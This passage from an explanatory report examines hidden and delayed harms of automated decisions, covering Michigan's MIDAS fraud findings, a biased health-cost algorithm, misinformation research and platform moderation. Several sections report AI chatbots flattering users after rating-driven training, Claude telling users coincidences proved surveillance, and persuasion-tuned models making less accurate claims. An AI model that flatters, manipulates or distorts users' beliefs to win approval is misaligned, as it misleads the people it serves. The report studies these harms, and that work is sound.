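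A doctor who reviewed the radiotherapy decisions one by one would see patients with poor forecasts die, as the model had predicted. Nobody would see how long those patients would have lived with treatment. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) describes a similar limit in research on the costs and effects of medicines. AI has brought measurable gains there in tasks with an observable right answer, such as extracting data from trials, but Baser's earlier review found no such gains where the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise.

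The loop can also run through several organisations. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes a fictional story in which employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some of the rejected applicants stay unemployed and steal to get by, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then lead the algorithm to predict higher risks of arrest. An employer knows only that it rejected someone whom the police later arrested, so the rejection looks like a good decision.

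### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some decisions prevent an organisation from learning whether they were right. Suppose a lender's algorithm approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, 570 of whom repay. It rejects the other 400, although 300 of them would have repaid. The lender's records contain only the approved loans, so the algorithm appears to be right 95% of the time. Over all 1,000 applicants, it is right 67% of the time. The 300 wrong rejections are missing from the records, so the lender's next algorithm will not learn from them if it is trained on the same records.

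The lender loses some interest on those 300 loans, but a rejected applicant may lose a business or a home. This external cost would not appear in the lender's accounts even if someone discovered the mistake.

### What a reviewer can see in a single case

Human review can work even when the harm is years away, because a reviewer can recognise an error without seeing the harm it does. For example, a clerk who reads a claimant's file can find out that a fraud accusation is false without knowing whether the claimant will lose a house over it.

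A harmful decision can look sound on its own. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health even though nobody could notice the amount in a particular meal, so an inspector who tasted every dish would pass them all. Similarly, an algorithm may treat one group of people worse than another through thousands of decisions that each look reasonable. To discover this, someone has to compare the groups in an aggregate audit, which checks the totals across many decisions. Two American cases, one in Michigan's unemployment office and one in healthcare, show how much a reviewer's ability to catch an error depends on whether it is visible in a single file.

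### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan introduced MIDAS after the 2008 recession left its unemployment agency deep in debt. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that state auditors had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) says MIDAS was designed to save money by removing human review from the claims process.

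From October 2013 to August 2015, the computer issued fraud findings by itself. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes a woman named Colvin who received a letter demanding more than $13,000 in repayments and fines. She had been eligible for the benefits she claimed after a cleaning company let her go. The letters were also hard to dispute. In Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015), a lawyer for the Sugar Law Center, which sued the agency in April 2015, says the findings did not explain where the supposed discrepancy came from.

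As late as August 2015, state officials said the system saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). The agency stopped the automatic findings that month and later began to review them.

| Review of fraud findings | How the agency had decided the cases | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results, December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
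| Interim results, May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final results, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final results, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate reported in Michigan Public's *State review* comes from the first, smaller review. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the 85% and 44% figures, which should be compared with each other. Together they cover everyone who received a fraud penalty in those 22 months and did not appeal.

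Even these two figures do not measure how many errors the investigators prevented. The agency did not refer cases at random, so those that went to an investigator may have had stronger evidence of fraud. The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, which left out anyone an investigator had cleared. The 44% is therefore the share of accusations upheld by investigators that were wrong. Nobody knows how often the computer was wrong in the cases it referred, but if it was wrong in 85% of them and investigators dropped no true accusations, they would have had to catch about 86% of the false ones to bring the share down to 44%.

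Human reviewers give little protection against a bad rule if their instructions contain the same rule. The investigators also made one of the computer's mistakes. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned about $460 every week, even while on benefits. According to State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this practice accounted for 72% of the interim reversals, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed it. It had affected about a third of all the cases in the interim review, although staff had been involved in every one.

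A reversal did not always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not. In most of the final reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The error was calling this fraud, which brought heavy penalties.

Still, a person could have found this error by looking at individual cases. The state later reversed, on average, eight or nine of every ten findings that the computer made alone. An employee who picked ten at random, called the claimants and checked their wages without averaging them would probably have known within days that something was badly wrong. Without such a check, the agency issued roughly 1,550 false findings a month, or about 6,000 between the lawsuit in April and August, when the automatic findings ended.

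The agency had little financial reason to look for errors. According to Michigan Public, the fund that receives fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud, but a false accusation could bring in as much as a true one. In the cost formula, the penalty p would then equal −r, because an error earns the agency the same amount as a correct decision. The value of a correction, r + p, would be zero, so the agency would gain nothing financially from checking its decisions.

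Claimants bore most of the harm, and much of it came later. Carr reports that people lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years afterwards. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reported that the state was refunding $20.8 million, and that Democrats in the state legislature objected that this left out court costs and late-payment charges. In January 2024, more than ten years after the first automatic findings, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people.

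### A health algorithm that predicted costs

In the healthcare case, people did review the algorithm's results, but they could not see the fault. American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses, and many use commercial software to choose them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used program gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra help automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider whether they should receive it.

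At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and its makers treated cost as a stand-in for need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and mistrust of doctors kept them from getting as much care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score. If the hospital had selected patients by illness, the share of Black patients in the top group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

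A single patient's file would not have revealed this bias, because the score was a reasonable forecast of that patient's costs. An audit of the totals could also have missed it, because the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with measures of health, such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

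The doctors' involvement made little difference. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended. They also saw one patient at a time, so they had no easy way of knowing that patients with the same score elsewhere were healthier.

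### When users like the harmful answer

Chatbot users can rate an answer immediately with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives companies feedback that Michigan's agency lacked. But these ratings measure whether the user is pleased, so they can miss harmful answers that users like.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

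Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. The company also compared the reactions of a small group of users who had the update with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but none named flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the update because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

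OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began to withdraw the update the following Monday. This was quick by the standard of the faults in other AI products described earlier. The public reaction probably helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Willison (2025) calls the episode a big story and mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it. An update with a milder fault might have kept getting good ratings for months.

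The testers had noticed something in individual conversations that did not show up in the totals, the reverse of what happened with the health software. But their doubts were vague, and testers must often feel that a new version is slightly off when nothing serious is wrong. OpenAI has since promised to consider stopping a release over such impressions, even when the measurements look good, and to test for flattery directly.

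A study of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggests that the problem extends beyond one bad update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could lead users to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude told people that everyday coincidences proved they were under surveillance. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this severe potential daily.

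Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its judgement, in ways that did not fit their own values. Many of these users said they regretted it, for example after sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

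That difference makes sense because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who have come to believe in a plot against them feel that Claude has helped. Users can therefore report harm they recognise through their ratings, but they can also rate a conversation highly when the harm is a mistaken belief.

The study has important limits. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation and could seldom tell what the user did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Only some users give ratings, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. In a further test with 360 artificial prompts, they chose between Claude's answers using a scoring model of the kind that AI companies use in training. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often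 the harmful kind appeared. That is less worrying than the raw ratings, but it means this form of training would not have removed the problem.

A person reading the worst of these conversations could often spot the error without finding out what happened to the user, because Claude claimed certainty about things it could not know, such as a stranger's motives. But such cases are too rare to find efficiently by reading conversations at random, which would also intrude on many people's privacy. Sharma and colleagues instead had a small AI model discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one classified the rest. In tests, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

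### How to find the harm sooner

Appeals let people affected by a decision report errors the organisation has missed. In Michigan, however, appeals settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7%. People cannot appeal against a finding they have not read, and they will struggle to answer one that comes without reasons. Patients the health software passed over had even less chance to object, because they had no particular reason to think anyone had considered them for extra help.

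Appeals also give a lopsided picture of accuracy. In appeals of all kinds, administrative judges changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and hearings often bring out new facts. Someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to appeal. A sudden rise in successful appeals is still a useful warning, as is a rise in reviewers' corrections.

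An organisation can learn about people who do not complain by following up a random sample of decisions. It might call 200 claimants one month after the decision and again after a year, and ask what happened. When Michigan's agency reviewed its old findings, 15% of the interim reversals happened because staff reached the claimant and learned something new. A harm that takes a year to appear will still take a year to find, but with follow-up the organisation does not also have to wait until enough people have found a lawyer.

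When a decision hides the outcome, the organisation has to make some decisions differently to see it. The lender could approve 20 of its 400 rejected applicants, chosen at random. About 15 would repay and about five would default, which would be a strong sign that the algorithm was rejecting good customers. A hospital cannot take such chances with cancer patients, but it can run a trial in which some doctors see the model's predictions and others do not, and compare how long their patients live. Grimon and Mills used the same approach in a child protection trial. They counted injuries to children, so a risk score whose predictions were merely self-fulfilling would not have looked like a success.

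Incident reports can bring together complaints that look like separate disputes. A single claimant who denies fraud is easy to dismiss, but twenty with the same story suggest a fault in the system. The Sugar Law Center sued four months before the agency stopped its automatic findings. Public collections of incidents tend to come later, because someone must first trace the harm to the software. The AI Incident Database's entry on MIDAS, for example, includes the Detroit Free Press report *Thousands of unemployed in Michigan wrongly accused of fraud* (2022), published seven years after the automatic findings ended. Reports are even less likely when the victims are pleased with the answer, as some of Claude's users were.

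Outside researchers can look for harms that nobody has reported, but companies seldom give them enough access, so most have to test commercial software from outside and guess why it behaves as it does. Obermeyer and colleagues, unusually, could see the health software's inputs, what it predicted, the scores it produced and how the patients fared. After they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

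That manufacturer cooperated voluntarily, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that others might not. A company can also study its own users without showing their conversations to anyone else, as Anthropic did with Sharma and outside researchers. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave the classifying models, so other AI companies could run the same analysis. For now, those companies are largely free to decide whether to run it and whether to publish what they find.

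## Misinformation as a harm that is hard to measure

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person who spreads it means to deceive. When an algorithm recommends a hoax, the platform can count how many people saw it, but not how many believed it or acted on it. Suppose a false story about a vaccine reaches a million people. If one in 100 believes it, and one in ten of those refuses the vaccine because of it, the story prevents 1,000 vaccinations. If one in 10,000 believes it and one in 100 of those refuses, it prevents one, but the platform's records would look the same in both cases.

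To estimate the harm, researchers need to know how much false content people see, how often it changes their beliefs, and how often the new beliefs change what they do. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours market solutions, describes several obstacles, including that researchers disagree about whether accurate but misleading stories count as misinformation, and that platforms hold most of the data and often restrict access to it.

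Beliefs also have many causes. The institute cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks many people seek out content that confirms their worldview, whether or not it is true. Someone who shares a hoax about election fraud may have distrusted elections for years. A simple comparison of people who did and did not see the hoax would then exaggerate its effect.

### How much false content people see

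*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a study by Meta and outside academics of how posts spread among American adults on Facebook from July 2020 to February 2021. Of the roughly 12.1 million posts shared at least 100 times, fact-checkers had labelled about 114,000, just under 1%, as misinformation. The true share was probably higher, because fact-checkers examine only some posts. A tiny minority of users, who tended to be older and more conservative, drove the spread of the labelled posts.

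Another study tested whether Facebook's ranking algorithm increases exposure to untrustworthy sources. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group of users saw the newest posts first, while a comparison group kept the algorithm. The first group spent much less time on Facebook, but the share of their feed from these sources was more than two-thirds higher. The algorithm therefore seemed to be protecting users from such sources.

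In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) dispute that conclusion. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud, which the published study did not report. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% between election day and early March 2021.

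If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and did not affect the chronological feed, Facebook's normal algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This estimate probably overcorrects, because the fall began nearly halfway through the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Nobody outside Meta can do the calculation properly, since the company has not disclosed when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

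The dispute is about how the algorithm normally behaves, but figures from both sides suggest that Facebook can considerably reduce exposure to misinformation when it tries. The study of how posts spread found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, around the time Meta introduced emergency measures. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some Facebook employees say the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

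The timing of an experiment can also affect its result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed on X, formerly Twitter, month by month. The switch increased users' engagement in about a third of the months, so an experiment run in a single season could easily give an atypical result.

### Whether it changes beliefs

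The 2020 experiments changed what people saw far more than what they thought. Users with a chronological feed were no less polarised than the comparison group, knew about as much about the election and were about as likely to vote. In another experiment, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Removing reshared posts reduced the amount of untrustworthy news people saw but did not detectably change which factual claims they believed.

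The researchers also paid people $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and paid a comparison group $25 to leave for one week. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Those who left Facebook knew less about recent news but were slightly better at telling true from false in circulating claims, such as those about COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots. The improvement was 0.042 standard deviations, which would move an average person up less than two places in a ranking of 100 people. After adjusting for the number of outcomes they had tested, the researchers could not rule out chance as the explanation.

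An experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off may show so little partly because its effects on opinion can persist. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on current politics in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not move back.

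Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with, although the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. The study measured the effect of a feed that favoured conservative content, which is not necessarily false.

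Moving particular posts within a feed can have a quicker effect than changing the whole ranking method. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X users' feeds. Within a week, this changed how hostile the users felt towards the opposing party.

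Chatbots can change people's minds in direct conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and elite competitive debaters discuss British policy questions with members of the public. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI models moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Most of the effect later faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

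People in these conversations mostly could not tell when the AI or human persuader was wrong. A persuader who made inaccurate claims more often was hardly more likely to seem dishonest, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports that in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

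AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI was much less effective when it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, but telling people beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to discuss a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally.

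Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings, it raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still noticed something, since they were more likely than others to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more forcefully,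 but more users would probably notice.

### Whether it changes behaviour

The most concrete estimate of harm comes from a study of COVID-19 vaccination, which attributes most of the harm to stories that fact-checkers had not flagged. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Headlines that suggested the vaccine was dangerous lowered that intention, whether they were true or false. The researchers then used people's ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link in early 2021.

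Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total. They were more persuasive per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, but far fewer people saw them. According to *Study*, a report by the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. The unflagged links lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The most viewed link, a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

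Allen and colleagues also made an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so a fall of 2.28 points means about 5.3 million people changed their minds. The estimate therefore implies that more than half of them acted on that change. It also assumes that a headline has the same effect on someone scrolling through Facebook as on someone reading it for a survey. Velez and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this, although a frightening headline that reaches a fifth of a platform's users is very different from an occasional remark by a chatbot.

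There is less direct evidence on behaviour. The experiment in which people left Facebook or Instagram ruled out effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI raised donations to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a possible £1. About four and a half months later, they detected no effect on a new donation decision.

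### The dispute over slow effects

A good deal of evidence supports the view that the harm is overstated. People see few outright falsehoods, those who do are often already inclined to believe them, and large changes to people's feeds have changed their political attitudes little. Persuasion also tends to wear off. The R Street Institute quotes the researchers Andrew Guess and Benjamin Lyons, who wrote that effects on voters' preferences and on elections "have yet to be reliably detected". It also warns that people have often panicked about new technologies, and that rules to control content could do more harm than the content itself.

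Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that experiments on individuals can miss effects on a society. They compare tests that take people off social media for a few weeks to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a two-week study of people who quit smoking would show irritability and weight gain but miss the health benefits.

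Effects can also spread from person to person. In an earlier American election, Facebook showed some users a message that let them announce they had voted and see which friends had done the same. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing only people who received the message with people who did not would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. False stories may spread in a similar way, and people in a comparison group will hear them from friends.

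This argument shows why a short experiment can miss a large effect, but it is not evidence that the effect exists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between people can also dampen an effect or reverse it. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some direct support, because the accounts people began to follow under the algorithm stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was switched off. Velez and colleagues surveyed people during the eight weeks to see whether effects built up, and found no clear sign that they did. But there was little to build up, because people whose chatbot argued for basic income had only three conversations on average that mentioned it, and people whose chatbot argued against it had fewer than two.

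An effect can be important and still be too small for any practical experiment to find, which is a problem for both sides. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of 1 point in the imaginary vote, but their result was compatible with anything from 3.7 points in the intended direction to 1.6 points the other way. An experiment of the same design would need about 3.7 million people to reliably detect a shift of a tenth of a point, though a shift that small could decide a close election.

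### Deciding what to review

A platform can decide which stories to check without knowing exactly how much harm they do. Suppose a fact-check costs $100 and one in 20 checked stories is false, so that finding each false story costs $2,000. If stopping that story prevents a million views, the work is worthwhile as long as each view does more than 0.2 cents of harm. If it prevents only 1,000 views, each would have to do more than $2 of harm. The harm per view is a guess in both cases, but reviewers achieve more by starting with the stories that will reach the most people. Allen similarly recommends giving priority to the accounts with the most followers.

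The Chicago Tribune story's reach alone would have brought it to a reviewer's attention, but a reviewer who checked only its accuracy would have passed it, because the doctor had died and the authorities were investigating. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have to judge what people would conclude from the headline. Long videos can be just as difficult. In *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), Taiwan FactCheck Center quotes Claire Wardle of the non-profit First Draft, who gives the example of a rambling three-hour conspiracy video that even people may struggle to assess.

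### YouTube with fewer reviewers

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its roughly 10,000 reviewers home. Normally, software flags videos that may break the rules and people check them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in a typical quarter. With fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only what they had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove videos without review. It chose the second, knowing that the software would take down many videos that had broken no rule.

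Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) reports the results, from which the percentages below follow.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

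The increase in removals was smaller over a full year, at 27%. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports about 9 million removals in the same quarter of 2019. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives a lower figure of 5.6 million removals for early 2020, but the same numbers of appeals.

People appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but appeals succeeded twice as often in the second, which strongly suggests that a larger share of removals was wrong. The true share is unknown because most owners of removed videos never appealed. They also had less reason to appeal than before, since YouTube generally did not penalize channels for videos removed by software alone. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 42% of the removed videos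 had no views, so many of the mistakes would have affected few viewers.

YouTube had deliberately accepted more wrongful removals to miss fewer harmful videos, especially where it suspected violent extremism or danger to children, so the episode was not a pure test of whether people are more accurate than software. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. If YouTube had set the same software to remove videos only when a violation was nearly certain, there would have been fewer wrongful removals, but more harmful videos would have stayed up. Reviewers had let YouTube avoid that choice, because the software could flag videos freely and people could clear the acceptable ones.

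The episode also provides little evidence about misinformation in particular, because child safety, spam and nudity accounted for 8.7 million of the 11.4 million removals. In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that the company was bringing back more reviewers. Tubefilter (2020) reports that he considered trained people especially useful for nuanced decisions, such as those about medical misinformation, hate speech and harassment.

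### Facebook and Instagram in the same months

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, but it removed less content on some of the most serious subjects. Between the first and second quarters, action against posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram, according to Gizmodo. Facebook's figure had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so the shortage of reviewers cannot explain the whole decline. On Instagram, action against child nudity and sexual exploitation fell by about half. Rosen (2020), then a Facebook vice-president, explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relies heavily on people to review these subjects and to help improve the software that finds them.

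Facebook acted on more content where its software was better. It acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first, after extending its automatic detection to more languages. Rosen's figures do not measure how many of these decisions were correct.

Facebook also lost much of its ability to measure the harm. It could not always offer appeals, and it could not estimate how much violent content and adult nudity users were seeing. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. Instagram had restored 16,200 posts in the first quarter after appeals against removals for child nudity or sexual exploitation, and it restored ten in the second. Instagram is very unlikely to have stopped making mistakes. YouTube kept its appeals open and put extra resources into reviewing them, so its mistakes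 appeared in its figures.

### From fact-checkers to user notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users attach notes to misleading posts instead, as X already did. Under X's system, volunteers write and rate the notes, and a note generally appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but it can leave a false post without one when the two sides can't agree. Research on X's notes has generally found that people share a post less after a note appears, but that many notes arrive too late to affect most of the post's spread. Delay would be a problem on Facebook too, where most resharing happens within about a day, according to Iyer.

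Notes could still help with the stories that did most to discourage vaccination. A story with an accurate but alarming headline can stay online, with a volunteer's note adding context such as how many people had received the vaccine without serious harm. Allen recommended such tools before Meta's announcement, saying that crowdsourced fact-checking "works surprisingly well". The R Street Institute also favours them, because a community of users can respond to new falsehoods without a central authority deciding what is true.

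Most moderation now starts with software, and human oversight tends to go to high-value accounts. In *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) write that algorithms make millions of decisions a day about removing posts and accounts, and that many are wrong because too few people oversee them. They cite a review of Meta's work in Israel and Palestine, which found that the company had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. As a result, it detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate.

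### False answers from chatbots

A chatbot's false answer is harder to check than a public post, because only one person may ever see it. Other users can't attach a note, and the platform can't use share counts to detect that a falsehood is spreading. A single conversation can also contain many claims. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, AI models made an average of about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. At two minutes per claim, a reviewer would need about 74 minutes to check one conversation.

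On average, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, so chatbots could reduce misinformation or add to it, depending on which ones people use. Since users rarely notice the errors, companies and outside auditors have to look for them. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. Human reviewers could check a sample of those answers for accuracy at the same time.

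### The cost to moderators and to free speech

Review can harm the people who do it. EFF writes that most social media companies rely on workers in poorer countries, who usually have insecure jobs and too little protection from the traumatic effects of what they see. An estimate of 50 cents a check covers a reviewer's wages but not this harm, much of which may appear only after the reviewer has left the job. Software can spare moderators some of the worst material, for example by finding and removing near-identical copies of a child abuse image that a person has already identified. But someone still has to look at new material and at the cases the software gets wrong.

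Critics object on free-speech grounds that reviewers will suppress things people are entitled to say. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed 7 million posts about COVID-19 and put warning labels on another 98 million. *Facebook Censors 7 Million COVID Posts in Second Quarter*, from the conservative Christian outlet Daily Citizen, calls this censorship. The R Street Institute argues more broadly that central control of content lets a few gatekeepers decide what everyone may read, and that competition between platforms would improve accuracy more.

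EFF shares the concern about speech but thinks human reviewers are essential to protecting it. Software often confuses terrorist propaganda with footage people have saved as evidence of war crimes, and EFF says this disproportionately harms Muslim and Arab communities. Wrongful removals on YouTube appear to have risen in 2020, when fewer people were checking the software's decisions, which supports EFF's view that reviewers are needed.

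If the rule itself is too broad, better reviewers do not answer the objection, because they will remove lawful speech more reliably. The vaccine study illustrates this difficulty, since it estimated that the most widely seen source of doubt was an accurate report in a major newspaper about a death that officials were investigating. Few people would want a platform to remove that report, but a less suggestive headline or a note about the vaccine's safety record might have prevented some of the harm.

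## Why late and hidden harms can justify stronger regulation

A platform that recommends a frightening story about a vaccine earns advertising income from it, while other people bear the harm from any illness that follows. The part of the harm from an error that falls on people outside the organisation is its external cost, x. Organisations have little reason to count x when deciding how much to check, so they may stop when more checking would still benefit the public.

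In the advert example, correcting an error is worth $10 to the video service (r + p), and a check by a perfect reviewer costs 50 cents (c). Suppose that each error also does $40 of harm to other people, such as viewers who lose money to a fraudulent advert. Correcting an error is then worth $50 to society as a whole, and the two break-even accuracies are

for the service: 1 − c/(r + p) = 1 − 0.5/10 = 95%

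for society: 1 − c/(r + p + x) = 1 − 0.5/50 = 99%

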